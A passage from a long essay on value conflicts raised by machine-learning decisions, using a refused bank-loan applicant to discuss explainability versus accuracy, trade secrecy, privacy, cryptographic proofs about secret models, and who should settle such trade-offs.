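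Van de Poel (2022), in a summary also called *Understanding technology-induced value change*, adds explainability to the paper's examples as a value that people articulated in response to opaque machine learning, but later calls it only a "(somewhat) new value". The qualification is right. The refused applicant may feel uneasy that software turned her down in seconds and nobody can say why. Naming the responsible manager or showing her that the bank approves men and women at equal rates would not remove this unease, so the older values of accountability and fairness don't seem to fully address it. But an applicant whom a loan officer refused in 1970 would also have wanted to know the reason. Explainability therefore looks more like an adaptation of the old expectation that people with power give reasons than an entirely new value.

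On some theories, explicability could not be a new value. Van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022) describes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's view that there are ten universal values, whose relative importance can change, but that new ones cannot be added. Many philosophers who think that values exist independently of our minds also hold that values cannot change. They could still accept that people's convictions about values change, and *Not a Good Fix* distinguishes this from change in the values themselves.

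The bank doesn't have to choose between these theories, because two old values can come into conflict for the first time. Doctors had always wanted both to protect dying patients and to save others. These aims came into conflict once ventilators could keep blood circulating in someone whose brain had stopped working and surgeons could transplant organs, because doctors then had to decide when such a patient was dead.

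### A rule that nobody wrote

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, explain what machine learning might have changed. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra checks. In traditional design, the office could guard against bias by leaving out ethnicity and any postcodes that might indicate it. The network could still behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody had written or foreseen, and that nobody could find by inspecting the network. They conclude that designers who use machine learning must pay attention to transparency, explicability and accountability.

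They also think that designers need a new list of values. An earlier list, which Batya Friedman and colleagues drew up for information systems in general, has 13 entries. It covers the accountability half of explicability, along with privacy and even courtesy and calmness, but it doesn't include intelligibility, which means being able to understand the system. Perhaps designers had less reason to ask for intelligibility when programmers wrote all the rules and somebody could read them. This fits the claim that opaque models prompted the demand, although lending law required reasons for refusals decades before anyone wrote principles for AI.

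*AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) makes a narrower claim of novelty, about systems that keep changing after release. Suppose the bank's model retrained itself every night and on Tuesday refused an applicant it would have approved on Monday. The bank would have to explain how the model had changed as well as how it reached its decision. Lending manuals change too, but somebody writes each amendment and can say what it was for. Van de Poel wants organisations to be able to return such a system to an earlier state if it develops badly. None of this applies to the bank's model 4.2, which changes only when the data scientists retrain it. Van de Poel also notes that opacity is much less of a problem for AI systems that don't learn, so whatever is new here comes from machine learning rather than from AI in general.

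### Reasons for refusals before machine learning

In the 1940s, American courts were already dealing with explanations produced after the fact. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had refused to let the managers of a utility company exchange shares they had bought during its reorganisation for shares in the new company. The SEC based its decision on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the decision. It refused to uphold the decision on any other ground, because courts must judge an agency by the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

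The SEC then reached the same result for different reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. The managers got a better explanation, but they still did not get their shares. In a 1962 case, the Court used the phrase "post hoc rationalizations" for reasons that an agency's lawyers think up after the decision. Post hoc explanations of models raise a similar worry.

The applicant's situation has a closer precedent. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, American lenders have had to give reasons to people they refuse. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the Senate's two purposes, which were to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves and to tell applicants what was wrong, such as a recent change of job or too much debt. Lenders must also keep records of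 a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the result. Winnie Taylor's *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* (1980) discussed how the duty to give specific reasons applied to statistical scoring systems as well as to loan officers' judgement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule lets lenders leave out much of what an applicant might want to know. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Regulators had thus accepted incomplete explanations so that people would read them.

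Lenders may also choose how to pick the main reasons from a score. The commentary allows them to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Under the bank's scoring table, everyone who just passed, with 60 or 65 points, has a savings account, because no other combination of rows gives those totals. Suppose that 40 per cent of these people also have low debt payments. Among all applicants, 60 per cent have low debt payments and 40 per cent have an account:

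| | The applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments below a third of income | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Savings account with the bank | 0 | 15 | 6 |

The applicant lost the most points for having no account when compared with people who just passed, but for her debts when compared with everyone. A letter could mention both here, but a lender with twenty factors would have to leave some out. With only a scoring table and some averages, a lender could therefore choose whichever true explanation it preferred.

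The other conflicts have precedents too:

| Conflict | Older case |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and trade secrecy | A US law of 1906 made sellers of medicines state how much alcohol, opium or cocaine they contained, but not the whole recipe |
| Good results and understanding | Doctors used aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works |
| Useful records and privacy | A US law of 1970 let credit bureaus report most unpaid debts, but generally for only seven years |

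### What a count of papers can show

In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024) counted the value conflicts discussed in research on medical AI. They searched five databases in March 2023 for work on AI, health and moral values, screened 2,568 studies and kept 115, in which they found 44 conflicts. The most common, between accuracy and transparency, appeared in 16 papers, or about one in seven. They use "transparency" broadly enough to include explainability and interpretability.

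They sort conflicts into three categories. In a *personal* conflict, one person holds both values. Someone with dementia may want a navigation aid that lets her choose her own way through a city but also keeps her out of traffic. An *interpersonal or intercommunal* conflict divides people or groups, as when radiologists want to be able to check a model's reasoning while their patients care more about its accuracy. In a *definitional* conflict, people disagree about what a value means. For example, some think health is the absence of disease, and others think it is the ability to pursue one's most important goals.

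The refused loan could produce all three. The applicant wants a decision that is both accurate and explained. The explanation might also expose the finances of the vet in her village, who would rather keep them private. When the bank promises "transparency", she may expect advice she can use, while a regulator expects to see the training data. The last is a disagreement about what a single value means, but it can block an agreement just as effectively as the other two.

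The counts can't show whether these conflicts are new. Every paper in the review concerned AI, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. To find out whether AI has made the conflict between accuracy and transparency more common, someone would have to run a similar search on older medical tools, such as printed risk scores. A count of papers also measures what researchers write about, which may differ from what happens in hospitals. Sixteen papers might describe sixteen separate problems, or repeat the same general claim that transparent models are less accurate.

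The difference matters in one of the review's own examples, a heat map that shows a doctor which parts of an X-ray influenced a model. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon say that adding this feature might lead to more wrong diagnoses. That could happen if developers changed the model so that it produced such maps, but a map that they calculate afterwards, like the bank's post hoc letter, doesn't change the model's output.

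The review does offer weak evidence that these conflicts are not new. None of its three categories depends on AI, and two of the three conflicts it describes at length are plainly older than AI. Nursing homes had to choose between residents' freedom and their safety when deciding whether to lock doors, and doctors have always needed private facts to treat people well. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon also cite a 2020 paper by Mark Sendak and colleagues, "The Human Body Is a Black Box", whose title quotes a contributor. They take the remark to mean that medicine has long accepted a lack of transparency.

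### What AI changed

AI has partly removed something that older arrangements relied on, the chance to improve accuracy and intelligibility together. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and in nearly all of them the formulas did at least as well. A lender that replaced its officers' hunches with a scoring table could therefore hope to become both more accurate and easier to understand. Machine learning began to separate these benefits, and by 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman was arguing that simple, interpretable rules were usually not the most accurate. So this conflict is fairly new in lending, though the gap in accuracy is often small.

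People produced explanations separately from their decisions long before AI, but the Supreme Court's remedy, which was to hold the SEC to the reasons it gave at the time, no longer works so well. When the bank refused the applicant, the only reason it recorded was that her predicted risk was too high. Any more helpful explanation has to come from a later calculation, although an inspector can at least test that calculation by rerunning the model.

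Picking out the main reasons from a scoring table also takes a separate step, but that step uses the exact points that decided the case. With 800 trees, the bank has to estimate how much each factor mattered. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, the CFPB noted that its rule is flexible enough for machine learning, because a lender may name a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. That flexibility doesn't help a lender whose explanation methods give different answers about which factors mattered.

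A more serious change is that a model can make decisions for reasons nobody ever held. The Senate expected the duty to explain to deter discrimination, which makes sense for a loan officer who would be ashamed to write down his real reason. But if a model has learned to count certain addresses against people, nobody at the bank chose to do so, and nobody has a guilty reason to hide. The duty can then deter only people who know or suspect what the model has learned, so it works only if the bank looks for such patterns before releasing the model.

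Even this change began with statistical scoring. A program may have set the points in the scoring table, and perhaps nobody believed beforehand that low debt payments deserved 25. But a manager can read four rows, ask whether each is acceptable, and adopt them as the bank's reasons by signing the table. A tree that makes five comparisons before giving a result can have $2^5 = 32$ endpoints, so 800 such trees can have 25,600 numbers in all. The manager can't adopt that many numbers as reasons, but can still approve the model based on its test results.

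Trade secrecy has changed because people can now use a system's explanations to copy it. A competitor could not have reproduced a loan officer's judgment by collecting every refusal letter the officer had written. But a thousand examples of a language model's written reasoning can be enough to greatly improve a rival model. The law on medicines worked by revealing the dangerous part of a recipe and hiding the rest, but partial disclosure protects a model less well if outsiders can collect thousands of disclosures and train on them.

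A bank with paper files had to pay for shelves and clerks, so it had a reason to keep few records. Software can log everything by default. Computers had begun to change the privacy of records well before machine learning became common. In 1989 the US Supreme Court recognised that a computerised summary of someone's criminal record threatened privacy more than the same facts scattered among courthouses across the country.

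Language models extend this change to ordinary writing. A person who read one conversation a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 185 years to read the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case. The time it took to read an archive used to protect the people whose letters were in it, even from employees with permission to open it. An employee with the same permission and a language model could search all 20 million conversations for mentions of an illness.

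## How can the conflicts be settled?

The bank can sometimes avoid a conflict by finding another way to serve one of the values, or reduce it by proving facts about its model without revealing the model. When neither works, somebody has to decide which value should take priority.

### Testing instead of explaining

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, about one in five patients developed it, and about one in ten of those died there. A team at Duke built Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis but gives no reasons for its scores. A nurse checks the scores and phones the doctor, who decides on treatment.

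In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe how their team won the staff's trust without such reasons. The team compared the network with other methods on the hospital's own records, registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets, and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. An outside board monitored safety. In a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on drug labels, the team warned staff that the network could not justify its scores and that nobody had tested it on patients in intensive care.

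Victor and Bélisle-Pipon call this bypassing a conflict, because procedures that secure accountability replace explanations. The bank could copy much of this by publishing the default rates it expects, letting an outside board suspend the model if the actual rates are higher, and listing the kinds of applicants it has little data on.

But a false alarm does much less harm in the hospital than at the bank. At the level the team chose, about four in five high-risk alerts were false, and each led to little more than a phone call. If the bank's estimates are accurate, 77 of every 100 people with the applicant's score would repay. The bank refuses all of them, and nobody reviews the decisions.

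At Duke, too, people still needed reasons. Nurses began reading a patient's records before phoning the doctor, because they expected questions. Sendak and colleagues concluded that the network's scores need not be explainable but that clinical decisions still need justification. They also concluded that getting from a score to a justified decision takes a lot of work, which nobody does at the bank.

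Victor and Bélisle-Pipon describe another bypass, which is to let people choose. Their navigation aid for people with dementia, for example, could have separate settings for safety and freedom. The bank could similarly let each applicant choose between the scoring table and the 800 trees. This wouldn't help someone who wants both the more accurate decision and the clearer one. And if applicants could try the second model after failing the first, the bank would lend to everyone either model approved, including more people who would default.

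### Asking for more when more is at stake

A bank might give full reasons for refusing a mortgage and a single sentence for refusing a €200 overdraft. The EU's AI Act similarly matches its requirements to the risk. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and imposes few duties on most others.

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) examines the draft of the Act and objects that this approach is itself a choice between values. People harmed by a system below the risk threshold get less protection, in return for lower costs and more innovation. Regulators must also decide whether it is worse to burden a harmless system or to miss a harmful one.

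The amount of money involved is a poor guide to how much a refusal matters. Someone who needs €200 to repair the car she drives to work may lose more from a refusal than someone who wanted €10,000 for a new kitchen. Small harms also add up. An overdraft model that wrongly refused 1 per cent of a million applicants would affect 10,000 people.

A more basic difficulty is that higher stakes strengthen both sides of some conflicts. The more a loan matters to an applicant, the more she needs both an accurate decision and an explanation if she is refused. The citizens' juries leaned towards accuracy for kidney transplants but towards explanations for criminal justice, so high stakes alone don't settle the choice. Scaling the demand for explanation to the stakes works better when explanation conflicts with cost, because a good refusal letter costs the same to write however much the applicant needs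 it.

### Showing different things to different people

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists ten ways in which AI principles interact and warns that developers who face a conflict may simply let one principle win. It suggests that designers ask to whom a system should be transparent, and about what.

In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) calls a conflict between values *superficial* if it disappears once people specify what they mean by a value, and *genuine* if it remains. Petersen's example is a program that predicts reoffending more accurately than judges do, but whose maker will withdraw it if everyone can see which facts it uses. Accuracy and transparency conflict if transparency means telling everyone which facts the program uses, but they may not if it means telling only certain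 people.

The bank could give the applicant her data and the main reasons for its decision, let an auditor examine the model, and show a court whatever the case required. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Layered audit trails likewise give different people different levels of access to records.

Redefining a value can also be a way to evade it. A bank could call its model transparent because its own engineers can inspect it, which would remove the conflict without helping anyone outside the bank. A redefinition is acceptable only if each person can still do what she needed the information for.

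Even if the division is honest, the applicant has to depend on people she can't check. The auditor may have been careless, or the bank may have shown the auditor one model and used another to refuse her.

### Proving something about a secret model

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that organisations deal with the swapped model by using cryptographic *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. The bank publishes a salted digest of its model, the same kind of digest that would let it erase records from its log. The digest hides the model but stops the bank from swapping it for another one later.

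A commitment alone doesn't show that the bank used the model in the envelope. To show that, the bank needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She hides them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether she swapped them, and the two of you repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. If you are right every time, she becomes convinced that the colours differ, but she never learns which ball is which colour.

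Proofs about models also rely on random checks. The software turns the calculation into a long list of equations and encodes them so that one false step would spoil most of the encoded version. Checking a few random places is then enough to catch a false calculation, and random masking hides the model's own numbers. For the refused loan, it could work like this:

1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a commitment, A, to model 4.2.
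2. When it decides the applicant's case, it makes a commitment, B, to her details and another, C, to the result.
3. It sends her the details, the result and the salts that open B and C, with a proof that the model in A turns the details in B into the result in C.
4. Software on her phone checks the proof.
5. If she sues, the court can order the bank to open A, and then see exactly which model it used.

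If every applicant's proof refers to the same A, the bank must have used the same model for all of them. Kroll and colleagues call this *procedural regularity*, meaning that an organisation applies the same rules, fixed in advance, to every case. A proof can also show that changing an applicant's sex would not have affected her score.

Kroll and colleagues stress that consistent rules may still be bad. The proof would also succeed if her file mistakenly included a stranger's debt, because it covers only the calculation. A model that ignored the field for sex could still use another fact as a substitute for it.

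The bank could also prove where its explanation came from. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that refuses a loan and would rather not reveal a reason the applicant could challenge in court. The explanation comes from LIME, which reruns the model on variations of a person's details, fits a simple formula to the results and reports the details with the largest weights. A dishonest bank could adjust LIME's settings, or keep drawing new random variations, until it got an explanation it liked. ExpProof lets the bank commit to its settings in advance, and generates the variations from two random numbers, one from the bank and one from the applicant.

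For neural networks and the standard version of LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. If the bank refused 30,000 people a year and each proof took no longer than this, one server could produce all the proofs in about a month. The proofs would show that the bank had run LIME honestly, but a model built to fool LIME could still pass the check.

The bank might also want to reassure the public. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, produced a proof in 343 seconds that a secret network with 47 million parameters met a measure of fairness. They gained speed by calculating the measure from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about its inputs, without running the model on particular people. Such a proof therefore wouldn't show how the bank's actual applicants fared, and somebody would still have to choose the measure.

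Proofs for language models take much more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. If the bank's mortgage chatbot gave 10,000 answers a day and each needed one such proof, the bank would need about 45 machines running day and night. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs are larger and include some of the model's weights and internal values. It also relies on an assumption about how models behave, where zkLLM relies on cryptography. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into layers, and each part of a layer needs a proof of less than 4 kilobytes. However, the time rises with size for the parts that relate words to one another, and the paper only projects the computation needed for a model on the scale of GPT-2,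 which dates from 2019.

A proof of *training* would go further by showing that the bank had built its model from the loans it declared. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website describes an early system that was still limited to logistic regression, a method about as simple as a scoring table. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes such proofs for large language models. These proofs could expose a bank that had secretly used extra data, but the declared loans might themselves reflect years of prejudice.

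A bank can now protect its trade secrets and still give outsiders good evidence about some kinds of model. The applicant must trust that the software on her phone is sound, but experts can check that software once for everyone.

### When one value has to give way

No proof can tell the bank whether preventing 200 errors in 10,000 is worth using a model that applicants can't follow.

A list of principles won't settle these conflicts. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that nearly everyone agrees AI should benefit humanity because the phrase commits them to so little. They think ethicists should study tensions between values instead, for four reasons. Studying these tensions connects general principles to particular cases, so people can apply what they learn from one case to others. It also brings disagreements about words such as "fairness" into the open, shows where research might make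 a choice between values unnecessary, and reveals which facts are missing.

The bank's ethics committee could benefit in all these ways by asking how many more wrongful refusals the bank should accept so that every refused applicant can understand the model. Somebody would have to measure how many more there would be, and the members would discover that they disagree, whereas they would all say yes if asked only whether the bank values accuracy and transparency.

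Whittlestone and colleagues recognise that a better question still has to be answered, and they think strict trade-offs call for a political process with extensive public engagement. Where research might remove the conflict, people must also decide whether to wait for that research. The bank can keep using its scoring table for another year without much harm, but patients may die if a hospital delays a better diagnostic system.

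Petersen compares three ways to handle a genuine conflict. The first is to rank the values. If accuracy always came first, the bank would have to use a model nobody could understand, even if it prevented only one error in a million. Always putting explanation first has the opposite fault, as the House of Lords committee's rule showed. Petersen found no detailed ranking for AI, though a European Commission document seemed to put human flourishing, progress and innovation above the rest. That ranking would not help when those three conflict with each other.

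Another approach is *monism*, the view that only one thing is valuable in itself. A utilitarian, for example, would choose the model that produces the most well-being and value explanations only for what they add to it. This settles every case in theory, but the committee would have to estimate how much refused applicants gain from understanding their refusals. Utilitarians would disagree about the estimate, and other people would reject the theory.

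Petersen prefers to accept that some conflicts have no uniquely right answer. He proposes that the people affected be heard, that scholars and politicians debate the options, and that a democratic process then decide. He allows a coin toss when both options are equally good and delay would be worse. But it is hard to know when people have thought enough to call a conflict irresolvable, and a lazy committee could do so too soon.

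Petersen's case against the alternatives is not very strong. Somebody could still write a detailed ranking, and disagreements about the facts are as much a problem for democratic deliberation as for utilitarianism. A better reason to accept that something is lost either way is that doing so encourages people to make up for the loss. If the committee chose the 800 trees, it could offer every applicant who is refused a loan a free review by a loan officer.

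Victor and Bélisle-Pipon describe two alternatives to bypassing a conflict: adding ethical theory or adding evidence about what people value. Naomi Jacobs's *capability sensitive design* is an example of the first, and gives priority to what people are able to do and be. In the loan case, it would favour an explanation that helps the applicant get credit over one that only satisfies her curiosity. But a theory will persuade only those who accept it. Evidence can show that most people want something, but that doesn't make it right.

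Oliver Burmeister suggests a way to use such evidence, in which stakeholders score each option on each value and give each value a weight. Suppose they score the bank's two models out of ten:

| | Accuracy | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring table | 6 | 9 |
| 800 trees with a letter | 9 | 4 |

If accuracy gets a weight of $w$ and intelligibility the rest, the trees win when

$$9w + 4(1 - w) > 6w + 9(1 - w), \quad \text{that is, if } w > 62.5\%$$

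Lowering the trees' score for intelligibility from 4 to 2 raises the threshold to 70 per cent, so a committee that gave accuracy a weight of 65 per cent would now choose the scoring table. The members can use the arithmetic to see exactly what they disagree about, but the result depends on scores and weights that nobody can measure.

### Choosing without a common scale

Some critics think that people shouldn't put such values on one scale. Orwat and colleagues warn that numbers can make political decisions look scientific, and that regulators may overlook risks nobody has quantified. A score of 4 out of 10 also suggests that people can give up a right by degrees, but some rights, such as the right to human dignity, should not be traded at all.

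The objection is partly right. Suppose the committee thinks neither model is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, the committee should prefer the trees if they prevented one more error in 10,000. If the members still think neither is better, the models weren't equal, and no single score can express how they compare. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable values.

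But people can often compare things without a common unit. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, pointed out that Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, though no unit measures creativity in both music and sculpture. In the same way, the committee can be sure that preventing one error in a million isn't worth leaving every refused applicant without a reason she can follow, though less extreme trade-offs are harder to judge.

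Lawyers have a way to reason about these too. Before European courts allow a restriction on a fundamental right, they put it through a *proportionality test*, which Orwat and colleagues describe as a possible guide for regulating AI. A regulator could put similar questions to a bank that wanted to withhold all reasons from the applicant to protect its formula:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the aim legitimate? | Yes, competitors could misuse the formula |
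| Does withholding reasons serve the aim? | Slightly, since one letter reveals little about 800 trees |
| Would something less harmful do? | Yes, a letter to her and the formula to the regulator |
| Is the harm out of proportion to the benefit? | No need to ask |

The bank's case fails at the third question, before anyone has to weigh trade secrecy against autonomy. The test is useful largely because it makes people look for alternatives first.

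Some cases do reach the last question. The American judge Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that one such balancing exercise was like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The committee only has to give reasons, such as that wrongly refused applicants can try another bank, or that the people refused are mostly poor and have nowhere else to go. Scalia's complaint would be decisive if the committee had to state a total. Others can check whether the facts it cites are true and whether it treated similar cases alike. Two careful committees might still decide differently, so it matters who sits on them.

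### Who should decide?

The bank knows most about its model, but it gains from secrecy and doesn't bear all the harm of a wrong refusal. Its engineers' priorities may also differ from the public's. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared a representative sample of 516 Americans with 607 online crowdworkers and 140 people who worked on AI. In the representative sample, 76 per cent put safety among the five most important of 12 values. The AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, chose fairness and dignity more often, and rated most values as less important.

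In one survey scenario, a bank's AI system automatically rejected thousands of loan applications. Across the groups, people tended to put fairness above performance for the bank, but performance above fairness for a medical clinic. In all the scenarios, most put privacy above performance. The survey didn't include a choice between accuracy and explanation. The only choice involving transparency was between transparency and safety, and more people chose safety.

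The survey predates ChatGPT, so its results are out of date. Most of the practitioners answered a call on Twitter, so they may not represent their profession. The 2026 survey of American job seekers is more useful because it measured how much people valued both explanations and fewer errors. It covered hiring, though, and loan applicants may feel differently.

Jakesch and colleagues write that opinion research can inform ethical reasoning but cannot replace it. They suggest that practitioners should have to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. This is a sensible use of a survey because it lets people see where practitioners depart from public opinion without forbidding them to do so.

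A majority's choice can also be unfair. If a bank approves 80 per cent of applicants, most of its customers will never need a refusal letter and might give up the right to one for a slightly lower interest rate. People who have been refused credit should have a say in that trade-off, and the law should guarantee some minimum that the other customers can't vote away.

Many of these choices fall to unelected people. Orwat and colleagues noted that legislatures and the highest courts normally balance fundamental rights, but that the draft AI Act left much of this balancing to companies and the bodies that write technical standards. They would decide, for example, how accurate a risk assessment has to be and how much a company must spend on it. Standards experts may be the right people to say how to measure a model's errors, but they have no special authority to decide whether a nurse in Aldersee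 should go without an explanation so that fewer other people are wrongly refused.

A better division would have the legislature set the minimum explanation that every refused applicant receives. A regulator, advised by a panel that includes refused applicants, would decide how much explanation beyond that minimum may be given up for accuracy. Courts would hear individual disputes. The bank would still have considerable influence because it would supply most of the figures. If it offered the panel only the scoring table and the 800 trees, the members might never learn that an additive model was nearly as accurate as the trees. The panel would need its own data scientist, with the right to make the bank test other models.
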